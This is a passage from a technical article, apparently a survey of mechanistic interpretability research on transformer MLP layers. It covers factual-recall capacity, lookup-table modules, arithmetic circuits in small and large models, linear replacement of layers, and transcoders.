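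In the score of a wrong answer, each of the other facts contributes the product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between values. By the calculation for superposition, each overlap is about 1/√*d*, so each product is about 1/*d*. The *F* products add up to only about √*F*/*d*, while the right answer scores about 1. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the cross-talk is about 0.1, so the matrix can hold ten times as many facts as there are dimensions.

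With 100,000 facts, the cross-talk is about 0.3, still well below 1. But there are now 100,000 wrong answers, and some will score higher than the right one by chance. The capacity therefore grows as *d*², the number of weights, divided by a logarithmic factor. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) looks for the exact threshold. The result depends on each answer belonging to only one question. If many questions share an answer, the capacity may be as low as *d*.

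### How a nonlinear layer reduces cross-talk

An MLP layer can transform the keys before it stores them. Let *φ*(*x*) be the list of neuron activations for the input *x*. If W_out is the sum of each value times *φ* of its key, the layer's output is

$$\text{output} = \sum_t v_t\,\big(\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

This is the same memory as before, except that the overlap is now between activations. A good *φ* keeps each key's overlap with itself at 1 and reduces its overlap with other keys.

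Garcia and colleagues do this with a gated MLP that has random reading weights and no activation function, so each neuron just multiplies two random readings of the input. Averaged over many neurons, and suitably scaled, the overlap between two sets of activations is then the square of the overlap between the inputs:

$$\phi(k)\cdot\phi(x) \approx (k\cdot x)^2$$

In 1,000 dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.03, and squaring reduces this to 0.001, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. With a limited number of neurons, the average is imprecise, which brings back some cross-talk, so a wider layer can hold more facts. Every neuron helps store every fact, and its reading weights are unrelated to any of them.

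Nichani and colleagues had already used a more complicated transformation to show that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of MLP weights. Garcia and colleagues removed most of the remaining inefficiency. They study the decoding margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong one. For *m* neurons and random keys and values, they prove that

$$\text{margin} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{m\,d}}$$

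where *C* is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as *md* grows in proportion to *F* log *F*. The number of weights, *W*, is proportional to *md*, so the number of facts can grow in proportion to

$$\frac{W}{\log W}$$

If there are as many possible answers as facts, the information limit is *F* log₂ *F* bits. No design can therefore beat this rate by more than a constant factor, provided each weight holds a fixed number of bits. (With limited precision, their own construction needs somewhat more bits than that.)

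However, the constant factors are large. For the same number of facts, Nichani and colleagues' construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version from Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the keys and values. That version still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent.

### Noisy keys and swapped layers

Inside a transformer, an MLP layer never receives exactly the key it stored. Attention usually gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, which shifts the input. Suppose "Rome" scores 1.00 for the exact key and "Paris" scores 0.98. The layer has stored the fact, but noise that raises the score for "Paris" by 0.05 would change the answer.

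Garcia and colleagues tested this by hiding a key among junk tokens and placing a trained, frozen MLP after a frozen attention layer. The MLP stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until the margin was clearly above zero, and more junk tokens meant more noise. The number of facts a layer can store in isolation therefore overestimates the number the model can use.

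They also tried replacing the whole layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sentences about books and their authors, with a frozen MLP holding the facts. Then they trained a new MLP on a revised list of facts and swapped it in without changing the rest of the model. When the new list changed 10% of the facts, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of new answers, rephrased prompts and unchanged facts. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity on the other words by only 2%.

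This test is a very favourable case for swapping, because the researchers built the transformer around a replaceable MLP and knew every fact the MLP stored. Nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in an ordinary model, and replacing one of its MLP layers would also remove whatever else that layer does.

### Could the facts be somewhere else?

The constructions prove that an MLP layer could hold facts at close to the best possible rate, but not that trained layers work this way. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent also reach near-optimal capacity on short sequences, but they may do so through a different mechanism. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can instead hold the facts in its attention weights, and in their experiments, models could make up for a smaller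 MLP with more attention parameters.

Both constructions also assume token vectors that don't depend on the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn these vectors and found a very different solution. In it, Merkel's vector would be roughly a sum of vectors for "German", "chancellor" and so on, one for each relation. The MLP only has to pick out the part the question is about, so it can be small. The total number of parameters is similar, but most of the facts are stored in the token vectors.

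They tested this in small trained models by freezing the MLP and giving the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without retraining, which a layer that had memorised the old ones could not do. These models represent each subject as a single token. For names made of several tokens, the researchers suggest that the same structure might form in the middle layers. Early MLP layers could then still store the facts, as in the standard account of recall, while later ones only select among them.

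### Adding a lookup table

If much of what early layers do is look up fixed information about names and phrases, a model might do better with a lookup table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this with Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two and the last three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into addresses in large tables of learned vectors. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the residual stream and scales down any that don't fit the context. The module adds the result to the stream.

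One study compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same data. The first had 72 selectable experts per layer. The second had 55 per layer and a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of the remaining experts.

| Benchmark | Experts only | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
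| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, the two most direct tests of factual recall improved least. This would make sense if the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can hold, and the table mainly reduces how much the other layers have to compute. In smaller experiments, the best split gave the table 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on any given token. Giving it much more made the model worse, because a table can't do the experts' computation.

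Cheng and colleagues argue that a model normally uses its early layers to assemble names. In an example they take from earlier work, a model needs about six layers to go from representing "Wales" as the country to representing Diana, Princess of Wales. In the model with the table, layer 5 activations at the ends of names were most similar to those from around layer 12 of the model without it, and the logit lens showed predictions settling in earlier layers. They conclude that adding the table is equivalent to making the model deeper. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because similar activations don't prove that the layers did the same computation.

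When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They take this to mean the table is the main store of facts. But, like an entity cell, the table might only give the model access to Diana, while later layers hold the facts about her.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with this kind of memory. Its method changes facts by editing only the table. On CounterFact, the edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of rephrased ones, and answers about similar subjects barely got worse. Different words before a name can lead to different table entries, so the method edits the entries for several phrasings together. As with ROME, successful edits don't show that the table held the old facts.

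## What do MLP layers compute besides looking things up?

A model can give Angela Merkel's mother tongue only if it has stored that fact, because her name doesn't imply it. But a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store the answer to 57 + 68. Researchers have looked for this kind of calculation in MLP layers, first in tiny networks trained on a single task and then in ordinary language models. They found an exact algorithm in the tiny networks. Their findings in language models are harder to classify, partly because the line between calculating and looking things up is less clear than it seems.

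### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A table of memorised sums can't answer unseen pairs, so the network must have learned something more general.

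It had learned to treat each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. The vector for the number *a* contains cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network gets the angle of the sum from two identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

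$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer. This score is linear in the two quantities above, so the output weights can compute it.

A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

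The difficult step is multiplying the cosines and sines. Attention can bring both numbers, *a* and *b*, to the final position and add their vectors, but if it adds them in fixed proportions, no linear layer can then produce the right answers, even for addition modulo 2. The logit for "0" minus the logit for "1" would have the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), so its values for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same sum as its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the first two values have to be positive and the other two negative.

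An activation function that squared its input would solve the problem, because

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

An MLP layer can approximately multiply two numbers, because *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. One neuron can take *x* + *y* as input and another *x* − *y*, and their value vectors can have opposite signs, so that one output is subtracted from the other. If the neurons squared their inputs, *x* = 3 and *y* = 2 would give (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A ReLU neuron doesn't square its input, but several of them with different biases can add up to something close to a square.

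In the trained network, 433 of the 512 neurons behaved much as if they were computing such products. For each of them, a formula made of products of two sines or cosines, all with the same *k*, explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Two attention heads also did some of the multiplying, because attention weights depend on the input. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 activations with these formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Keeping only the parts that contribute to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) reduced the loss by 77%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions that the output weights use to read these quantities made the network worse than random guessing.

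This is about as complete as evidence for a mechanism gets. During training, the network replaced a lookup table with an algorithm. It built the trigonometric circuit gradually while still relying partly on memorised sums, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only when it discarded the memorised sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs.

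### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

That study established the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the ReLU neurons compute one from the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a similar network trained on addition modulo 59. That network's attention always gives the two numbers equal weight, so the MLP layer has to do all the multiplying.

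Averaging the two vectors already gets part of the way to the answer:

$$\frac{\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The right-hand side contains *half* the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double it. Each neuron has a phase *φ*, a fixed offset on the circle. Leaving aside the factor with *a* − *b*, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)), and its weight on the score for answer *c* is cos(*wc* + 2*φ*). The phase in the output weight is twice the phase in the reading. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread around the circle, their sum approximates an integral with a known value:

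$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the score the network needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimated area under the curve. Here is the calculation for twelve neurons with phases 30° apart, when *a* + *b* is 0 and *c* is the right answer, 0:

| Phase | Activation | Weight on the answer | Contribution |
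|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 each | 0.5 | 0.43 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 each | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| The other seven | 0 | varies | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.37. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle (30°, or 0.52 radians) gives 0.72, close to the exact value of 0.67. For an answer a quarter of a turn away, the contributions cancel to 0, and for an answer half a turn away, they add up to −1.37.

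In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the real neurons came within 3% to 5% of the integral. The researchers also derived a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input, but this limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. They then trained 150 more networks from other random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron wrote the same frequency it read, and in 54 of those 100 the phases were roughly evenly spread. The account therefore fits many of these networks well, but not all.

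The factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) could be left aside in the integral, but it affects the network's output. When *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, it is close to zero, so every answer gets nearly the same score. The neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which helps in exactly those cases.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that different training set-ups can produce different circuits even for this one task. How simple a circuit looks can also depend on how researchers describe it. Networks trained to *multiply* modulo a prime had seemed to need every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they need only a few when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 is 2⁵. These powers repeat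 every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, which is 2. The network adds the exponents, and this addition looks complicated only when the numbers are listed in their usual order.

### Comparing years in GPT-2

A language model does much besides arithmetic, so there is less reason to expect such a clean circuit. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with incomplete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. On average, the model gave sensible continuations 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest.

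They traced the computation with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other effects. The replacement activations came from prompts whose start year ended in "01". They found that attention heads copy the start year to the final position, where the last four MLP layers do the comparison. The gap was still 72.7 points when only this circuit received the real start year, but it fell to −36.6 points when everything except the circuit received it, meaning the model preferred years that were too early.

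Neurons in these layers can compute "greater than" together, but no single neuron can, because its value vector fixes which years it promotes and the input changes only how strongly it promotes them. Suppose one neuron promotes the years 34 to 66 and another promotes 67 to 99. If both are active after "1720" but only the second is active after "1750", their sum is a rough version of "greater than". In the second-to-last MLP layer, the summed contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly followed the "greater than" pattern, and adding more neurons made it sharper.

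The same circuit also handles some other prompts, such as a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". But it is also active when it shouldn't be. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a number above 32. And for "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model doesn't use it and repeats "32".

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They point out that the circuit could be a lookup table, with one entry for each start year that lists the later years. Performance hardly changed when they removed the directions that show the numerical order of the model's year vectors, so this order may not be evidence of a more general mechanism.

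### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama 3 8B. This model represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't simply line up the digits and carry as people do. For a prompt like "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers write the answer there from about halfway through the model's 32 layers, and a linear probe could recover it only from that point on.

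About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on a given operation. Many respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number.

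None of these patterns gives the answer alone, but together they can. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many numbers, and the right answer gains from the most neurons. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the logits of 31 numbers. Of those, only 158, 168 and 178 would also gain from a neuron for results ending in 8, and only 158 would gain from a third neuron for results from 140 to 160 as well. Chughtai and colleagues found that factual recall is additive in the same way.

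Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", and an automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. That figure is a little high, because they defined the types after looking at the neurons' activations, and they counted a neuron as a match if its strongest inputs overlapped with the heuristic's pattern by more than 60%.

The ablations are better evidence. Setting all the neurons of one type to zero reduced accuracy on prompts that fit that type's pattern by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and generally reduced it less on other prompts. The researchers also removed, for each prompt, neurons whose patterns it matched. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

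A shortage of matching heuristics does not explain the model's mistakes. The sums it got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons boosted the right answer slightly less in total. In Pythia, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage of training where the model was good at arithmetic, and the final set formed gradually. Unlike the trigonometric circuit in the modular network, they did not replace an earlier method.

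### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic in general, they should also matter when the sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in three Llama 3 models. It ranked the neurons in each late layer separately for symbols, words and code, and kept those near the top in all three. For addition and subtraction, a shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all performance, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing random ones.

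The paper also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. The paper concludes that models fail in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit.

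The first half of that conclusion explains less than it seems to, because these neurons write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run largely copies the answer. The experiment shows that the result comes from the same neurons in every format, but the failure could originate much earlier, such as in how the model processed the word problem. The neurons' roles also varied more than the title suggests. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, though the labels overlapped well above chance.

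### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report something closer to the clock algorithm in language models. They found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on several circles, plus a straight line for its overall size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 47 is at 7 on the circle of ten and, because it is odd, at 1 on the circle of two. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, and later MLP layers turn that position into an answer.

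They tested the description by activation patching. In a run with a different first number, they inserted either the original number's real activation or a reconstruction made only of the circles and the line. In the best layer, the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, and the reconstruction by 7.21. This is good evidence of how the model represents numbers, but weaker evidence of how the neurons combine them.

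*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the combining step to particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Asked a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by rotating around it. When the researchers patched the relevant directions from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model typically answered "14" or "114", and never a month. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a months question made it answer "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally.

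The sum first appears after the MLP in layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers looked for those whose value vectors point strongly in the directions that carry the answer. They found 28 among the layer's more than 14,000 neurons.

| Neurons set to zero in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All except the 28 | 86% |

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Those in the period-10 group, for example, have similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and write to the circle of ten. Within a group, the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle. The period-2 group has two neurons, which write in opposite directions for odd and even sums. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 13 or 15 when the sum is 14.

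Llama's MLP layers are gated, which makes the multiplication easier because each neuron already multiplies two readings, without building a product out of squares or rectangles. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the gate and the other with the second reading vector. In plain addition, all 28 used both vectors to read both numbers.

The twenty-eight neurons still need the rest of the model to add. Attention has to bring the numbers together, and later layers have to turn positions on circles into a token. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they didn't work out how it converts 14 to February. They also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the errors in the last row of the table came from sums of two large numbers.

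### Algorithm, heuristics or lookup?

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 3 as a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues count it as part of a period-10 group. A neuron with a period of 100 is active over one broad range of the sums below 100, so it looks like a range heuristic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found neurons for the last digit, the tens digit and the parity of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron counts are compatible too, since the 28 neurons are from a single layer and do one operation.

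Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form a system. In a bag of heuristics, unrelated rules happen to agree on the right answer often enough. In a clock algorithm, each group of neurons covers every possible remainder, and the groups together determine the answer to any sum in range. When Llama 3.1 8B adds small numbers, its neurons group neatly by period, which is evidence for a system, but the evidence is weaker for other operations. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the reconstruction from circles and a line raised the right answer's logit by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation. Perhaps models have something like an algorithm for addition and a looser collection of rules for the rest.

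The distinction between algorithms and lookup is less useful here, because an algorithm can be made of lookups as long as the table is much smaller than the set of problems the algorithm solves. One of the 28 neurons has a gate that responds when an hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. That is close to one cell of a five-by-five addition table. People also use a table when they add in columns, because they have memorised the sums of single digits.

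Testing a model on problems it hasn't seen is one way to tell whether it has such a compact method. The modular network clearly passes this test. The test is much harder to apply to Llama, because its training data isn't public and may include most sums of small numbers.

Models' mistakes are also evidence about how they do arithmetic. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, which would be surprising if it executed an algorithm cleanly. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98%, but it often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from the failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month. A model that applied a general rule for remainders would have no particular trouble converting 30.

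### How much nonlinearity does language modelling need?

All of these calculations depend on the MLP layer being nonlinear. But most text contains no sums, so these calculations don't show how much nonlinearity a model needs in general. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh measured this by replacing MLP layers with linear maps. For each layer, Balogh recorded the inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the single matrix and constant that best predicted the outputs. The table shows how much perplexity rose when a linear map replaced one layer and all the others were unchanged.

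| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Most MLP layers in the GPT-2 models can be replaced with little loss in performance, as can the middle layers of the largest Pythia model. Balogh suggests that architecture explains much of the difference between the two model families. In GPT-2, each MLP layer receives the output of the attention layer before it. In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP may have to do more of the computation.

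Balogh also used a very simple classifier, with one weight per dimension of the layer's input, to choose between the real layer and the linear map at each token. In GPT-2, it sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Surprisingly, it was barely better than chance at predicting which tokens needed the real layer. Perplexity still rose very little because the choice hardly matters for most tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the median token's loss by only 0.003, but for one token in twenty it raised the loss by 0.45 or more.

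At first, the classifier seemed to separate grammatical words like "the" from words with more content. This explanation failed when Balogh tried it on new text. Fewer than a third of the tokens that had seemed to need the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles still did in another set. Whether a token needs the layer apparently depends on the context that earlier layers have added, not on the token itself.

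Replacing a single MLP layer with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, but replacing many at once raises it much more. Replacing twelve of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 246%, or by 72% after some further training of the rest of the model. Each layer may be dispensable on its own partly because the other layers are still nonlinear and can compensate.

Balogh makes the bolder claim that some of the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". Making four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium linear and training the model further on Wikipedia lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text by 10.2%. But further training without any linear layers lowered it by 14.8%, so most of the gain probably came from the training. Only a version that mixed linear and nonlinear paths did better than this control, lowering it by 17.3%. On passages of fiction, perplexity rose by 38.6% in the model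 with four linear layers and by 19.7% in the mixed version.

### What an average can hide

Perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens, so it can stay nearly the same while a model gets much worse at something specific. Suppose replacing an MLP layer with a linear map raises the loss by 0.003 on 95% of tokens and by 0.45 on the other 5%. Perplexity rises by about 2.6%, which is typical of the middle layers in GPT-2 Medium, but on that 5% the probability of the correct token falls by more than a third.

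A model can lose a rare skill with little change in perplexity. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 1%, perplexity rises by about 0.05%. A linear replacement for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B might therefore barely raise perplexity on Wikipedia and still ruin the model's addition. This is a guess, because Balogh tested neither Llama nor arithmetic. But 28 neurons are enough to lower accuracy from 95% to 24%, and few Wikipedia sentences would depend on them.

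A layer's nonlinearity also doesn't measure how much it calculates. Meng and colleagues describe a linear map, the W_out matrix, as a memory, so a nearly linear layer could still be looking things up. A strongly nonlinear layer can also be equivalent to a lookup table. In Balogh's table, removing the nonlinearity does the most damage in the first layer of Pythia 2.8B. Because Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, that MLP receives only the token's own vector, before attention has added any context. It is therefore equivalent to a lookup table, like the MLP layers in the models that Jaiswal and colleagues trained.

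## Can an MLP layer be replaced by a more readable one?

A linear map is the simplest replacement for an MLP layer, but it loses whatever the layer computes nonlinearly. A transcoder is a nonlinear replacement with many more units than the original layer has neurons. Only a few units are active at a time, and they are usually easier to describe than neurons. Researchers have used transcoders to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Transcoders reproduce the original layer's outputs fairly well, but they sometimes compute them in a different way.

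### Tracing a feature through thousands of neurons

Suppose a model has a feature for Dallas before an MLP layer and a feature for Texas after it, and you want to know how strongly the first activates the second. The Dallas feature is a direction in the residual stream, and most neurons' key vectors overlap with it at least a little. The Dallas feature therefore affects the Texas feature through thousands of neurons, and each neuron passes the effect on or blocks it depending on what else is in the stream.

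An example with two ReLU neurons shows how the Dallas feature can raise the Texas feature in one text and lower it in another. Suppose the Dallas feature adds 1 to each neuron's reading. Neuron 1 raises the Texas feature by twice its own activation, and neuron 2 lowers the Texas feature by its own activation. In one text, Dallas moves neuron 1's reading from 1 to 2 and neuron 2's from −3 to −2. Only neuron 1 is active, so the Texas feature rises by 2. In another text, the two neurons' readings are swapped, so only neuron 2 is active and the Texas feature falls by 1.

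Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that patching and gradients measure one feature's effect on a later feature only for the text being tested. An experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. Averaging over many texts gives a general answer but no longer explains what happens in any particular text.

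### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders don't solve this problem, because they describe what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer computed them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied them to MLP activations in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). An autoencoder takes a vector of activations, computes a much longer list of feature activations, and uses that list to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activation, so only a few features are active on each input.

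A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the MLP layer's *input* and has to reproduce its *output*:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error in reproducing the layer's output, and the second is the sparsity penalty. If *λ* is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 3 adds 0.3 to the penalty, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.3.

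This is the formula for an ordinary MLP layer, so each feature has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, just as a neuron does. If you replace the MLP layers with transcoders, the direct contribution of feature *i* in one layer to the reading of feature *j* in a later layer is

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(v_i \cdot k_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Suppose the Dallas feature's value vector is (3, 1) and the Texas feature's key vector is (1, −1). Their dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the text. If the Texas feature has a constant of −3 and nothing else affects it, then:

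| Dallas activation | Contribution to Texas | Texas reading | Texas activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed weight describes the connection in general, and the activation determines how much it matters in a particular text. For features at different positions, the fixed part also includes the weights of the attention head between them, and you multiply the result by the head's attention to the earlier position. Dunefsky and colleagues take this attention as given and don't explain it. (The formula also ignores the rescaling before each layer.)

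To find what activated a feature, researchers compute how much each earlier feature contributed, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the process for each. Multiplying a feature's key vector by the model's input token vectors also shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests it detects mainly Polish surnames.

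They tested the method by trying to infer what randomly chosen features do without looking at any text that activates them. One feature in the ninth layer received contributions from features for semicolons at the current token, for years just before it, and for surnames and an opening bracket earlier. They guessed that it detects semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The texts that activated it most strongly did include such citations. Guessing first is more convincing than explaining a feature after seeing its top examples, when it is easy to notice only the connections that fit.

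### Are transcoders as good as autoencoders?

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. With the same number of active features, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder damaged predictions no more, and often less, than replacing the layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction. They chose the learning rate to suit transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have done as well. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable, a difference too small to be strong evidence that transcoder features are easier to interpret.

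Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage after adding a linear path from input to output:

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK replaces the sparsity penalty by keeping the *k* largest activations and setting the others to zero. The matrix W_skip handles the linear part of the layer's behaviour, so the features don't have to. This table compares these "skip transcoders" with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, each with 32 active features. The detection score is how often a language model given a feature's description correctly identifies whether a text activates that feature, where guessing would score 50%.

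| Model | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, autoencoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
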